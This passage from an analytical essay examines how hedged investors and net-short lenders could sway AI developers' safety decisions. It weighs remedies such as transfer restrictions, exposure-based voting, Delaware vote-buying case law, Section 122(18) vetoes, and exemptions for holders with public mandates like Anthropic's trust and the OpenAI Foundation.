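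The rules are weakest against private derivatives. As Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) explains, a vehicle can sign a contract with an authorised shareholder instead of buying shares, and the company has almost no way to find out. The shareholder stays on the company's books and keeps the votes, while the vehicle's investors take the gains and losses. A strict transfer rule can therefore create empty voters, because shareholders who can't sell their shares openly may sell the exposure privately.

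Transfer restrictions would work better if they also covered economic exposure. OnlyCFO quotes a standard clause for employee options that forbids arrangements passing on "any of the economic consequences" of ownership. This wording covers a cash-settled swap, which a ban on transferring shares may not. A company has to add it early, because in Delaware a transfer restriction generally binds existing shares only if their holder agreed to it or voted for it. Axios expected Anthropic to do little to enforce its restrictions, because lawsuits could have delayed its listing. Now that its Class A shares trade on Nasdaq, Anthropic cannot have its board approve each ordinary sale.

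### Changing who votes

Non-voting shares keep a partner out of shareholder votes but leave its contracts in place. They deny a vote even to partners that bear the full risk. Class N shares could gain votes if a holder sold them to a bank and kept the exposure through a swap. Anthropic could prevent this by refusing to convert the shares until the seller had given up the exposure.

A charter could count votes only from holders with positive net exposure, or in proportion to that exposure. Delaware law lets a charter depart from one vote per share and make voting rights depend on outside facts. Such a rule would have dealt with Perry's votes at Mylan. It would be expensive to administer at a listed company, where most investors hold shares through brokers and the company doesn't know who they are. An investor could also evade the rule by dropping its hedge on the record date or keeping it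 in an affiliate.

Anthropic would have found it easier to adopt such a rule before its listing, because Nasdaq generally forbids a listed company to reduce some existing shareholders' votes and not others'. A simpler measure against the voting of borrowed shares is to set the record date for voting later than the one for sending notices. Delaware has allowed this since 2009, and the voting record date can be as late as the day of the meeting. A later date shortens the time in which someone can vote shares they have already returned, but it also gives brokers less time to collect their clients' votes.

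### Directors with a conflict

If a director comes from a firm that has hedged its shares or invested in a rival, the board can ask them to recuse themselves, which means leaving the discussion as well as not voting. The director should also not receive the board papers, because early news of a pause would help the firm decide when to hedge.

Recusal deprives the board of the director's knowledge, and a director from an AI investor may understand the company's finances better than most of the board. Recusal also relies on directors reporting conflicts that they may not know about. For example, a partner at a venture capital firm could be unaware that one of the firm's investors had bought puts. A board policy could require the firm to report its own hedges before each important safety decision. Recusal does not affect a veto that the firm holds by contract, so an investor with both a board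 seat and a veto needs restrictions on both.

### Loan clauses against net short lenders

Since the Windstream dispute, some American borrowers have added clauses that take votes away from net short lenders. A lender that wants to declare a default must first state that it is not net short and provide evidence if the borrower asks. Many of these clauses also bar default claims over events the borrower disclosed more than two years earlier.

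Suppose lenders on a $10 billion loan vote on waiving a covenant after a training pause, and the waiver needs a majority. Lenders with $4.5 billion support it, others with $2.5 billion oppose it, and net short lenders with $3 billion also vote against. The waiver fails with 45% support, but it would pass with 64% if the net short lenders' votes were excluded.

The clause helps less when the borrower needs more time to pay, because each lender normally has to agree to a delay in its own payments. It also lets some lenders vote even though they have good reason to refuse a rescue. In the earlier debt negotiation, the lender refuses every offer once its swap pays more than 30, but it becomes net short only when the swap pays more than 50, the amount it would lose in a liquidation. If the swap pays between 30 and 50, the lender keeps its vote and still has a reason to let the company fail.

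A lower limit on insurance would cover more of these lenders, but it would also discourage banks that routinely insure large loans. Borrowers often exempt regulated banks for this reason, and sometimes exempt a fund whose swaps belong to a separately managed affiliate. Lenders can use either exemption to avoid the clause. An AI developer would also benefit if its suppliers' loans contained such clauses, since an insured lender to a cloud company can block relief for the developer.

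### What Delaware law does about a hedged vote

As of late 2026, Delaware has no general rule that takes away shareholders' votes because they have hedged their shares. The closest doctrine concerns vote buying. A Delaware court treated all vote buying as illegal in 1937, but *Schreiber v. Carney* (1982) replaced that rule with a test of fairness.

Lee discusses two later cases involving different kinds of vote buyers. In the IXC case (1999), a would-be acquirer had paid a large shareholder of the target to support the merger. The court let the vote go ahead, partly because the other shareholders could still defeat the deal. In *Hewlett v. Hewlett-Packard* (2002), the court said that managers who use company assets to buy votes must show that they did not harm the voting process. It indicated that even a vague promise of future business could count as payment. An AI developer that offered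 a supplier a larger chip order in return for votes could face the same burden.

The leading decision is *Crown EMAK Partners v. Kurz* (2010), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a fight for control of the marketing company EMAK. Donald Kurz, a director, had paid the owner of 150,000 restricted shares, which could not yet be transferred, for the right to vote them immediately and a promise of the shares later. When bought votes could decide the result, the court looks at whether the same person still holds both the votes and the economic interest. The court found that Kurz had bought both, so the deal was not improper vote buying. But he could not use the votes, because the deal broke the transfer restrictions on the shares.

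The second ruling may be more useful to a developer. The court enforced the restriction even though the shares had not formally changed hands, so clear terms in an investment agreement may achieve more than a claim of vote buying.

The vote-buying test fits hedged shareholders poorly. An investor who buys shares and later signs a swap has not bought votes separately from shares, although a court worried about the mismatch between votes and economic exposure could extend the test. Lee, writing before *Crown EMAK*, found support for extending it in the case that let a net short shareholder seek company records. The court said that inspection rights have a safeguard against bad motives that voting lacks. Lee also noted that vote-buying law does not address several empty voters who act independently.

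Delaware law gives more direct protection when a company asks other shareholders to approve certain deals with its controller. Under rules adopted in 2025, their approval protects such a deal from challenge only if it comes from shareholders with no material interest of their own in the deal. A hedge fund in Stark's position at M-Flex would probably not qualify, but the company would first have to discover the fund's other stake.

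### Section 122(18)

Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law, in force since August 2024, makes it easier to give an investor a veto. The legislature added it after a court struck down much of an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder, Ken Moelis, a veto over many of its board's decisions. The court held that the agreement took too much power from the directors. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late.

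Under the new section, a company can promise a current or prospective shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with that shareholder's consent. The company doesn't have to put the promise in its charter, so other shareholders need not vote on it. The section sets no minimum shareholding and doesn't take hedges into account. Unless the contract provides otherwise, an investor could shed nearly all its financial risk and keep its veto.

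The same freedom allows a developer to include the 2% clause. Directors still owe their usual duties when they sign and carry out such a contract, and no court can enforce a term against the company if that term contradicts the charter.

This last limit matters at OpenAI because its mission-only rule for safety decisions is a charter provision, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025). An investor's contract that required the board to protect the share price in a safety decision would contradict that provision and probably be unenforceable. An ordinary veto over issuing new shares might still be enforceable, even if the investor used it to make a pause unaffordable.

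Founders who try to increase their control after a listing may face a lawsuit. The Legal 500 reports that Cloudflare's founders were in the Court of Chancery in autumn 2026 after trying to add control rights seven years after the company's listing, and that a new suit challenged Meta's plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control. These cases concern founders' power, but they suggest that a developer should settle its voting rules before it sells shares to the public.

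### The case against strict matching

A rule that gave every holder votes in exact proportion to its exposure would remove the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to choose Anthropic's directors. The trust depends on its trustees being "financially disinterested", as Anthropic describes them. The rule would also take away the OpenAI Foundation's special control and leave it with only the votes for its shares.

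Tying control to exposure would shift power to the largest owners. At Anthropic, Amazon and Google would together hold about 28% of the votes, compared with 12.5% for the founders. Google would gain votes in a company that competes with Gemini. Counting related interests might remove those votes, but only if someone could estimate how much Gemini gains from Anthropic's losses.

Strict matching would also penalise ordinary risk management. A pension fund may hedge because one holding has grown too large, and a bank may insure a loan to keep lending. If they lost their rights whenever they hedged, some would refuse to invest and others would vote less. A minimum exposure, such as 2%, is less strict because it would let the investor with 4% pass on half its risk and keep its veto.

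### An exemption for holders with a public mandate

A developer could apply the minimum to investors and exempt holders that have a binding duty to the public. A reasonable exemption would have four conditions:

- A written mandate requires the holder to use the right for the benefit of people outside the company, and the holder cannot change it alone.
- The person who actually casts the vote or gives consent has no stake, hedge or job that would reward a particular answer.
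- Somebody independent of the company and the holder can enforce the mandate.
- The people whom the holder is supposed to check cannot remove its power on their own.

The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee comes close to meeting the conditions. The charter provision recorded by the California Attorney General binds both the committee's members and the company's board, and the agreement gives a public official a basis to enforce it. The Foundation's large stake in OpenAI is a problem under the second condition, although the same provision requires the members to disregard that stake.

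Anthropic's trust meets the second condition if its trustees have no related interests. The fourth is harder for it to meet because, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trust agreement should show who can sue the trustees for ignoring their purpose. The Founder LLC would not qualify because no published duty requires the founders to vote for the public's benefit.

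The exemption has to depend on who casts the votes. The two charities that gave Dario Amodei their proxies may have sincere public purposes, but he votes their shares. If the exemption depended only on who owned the shares, an investor could abuse it by giving shares to a friendly foundation and keeping control of the votes.

"Public" also needs a careful definition. A state-backed investment fund could claim to serve its country's citizens while pressing a developer to move faster than rivals abroad. The mandate should therefore cover everyone the company's systems might harm, but such a broad duty is hard for a court to enforce because two trustees could reach opposite decisions on the same release and both claim to be following the mandate.

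A holder that meets the conditions may still fail to act on safety. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting the holder's exemption to particular decisions, such as requiring more tests or delaying a release, and by making the holder publish its reasons. The developer would still depend on the holder to notice the danger in time.
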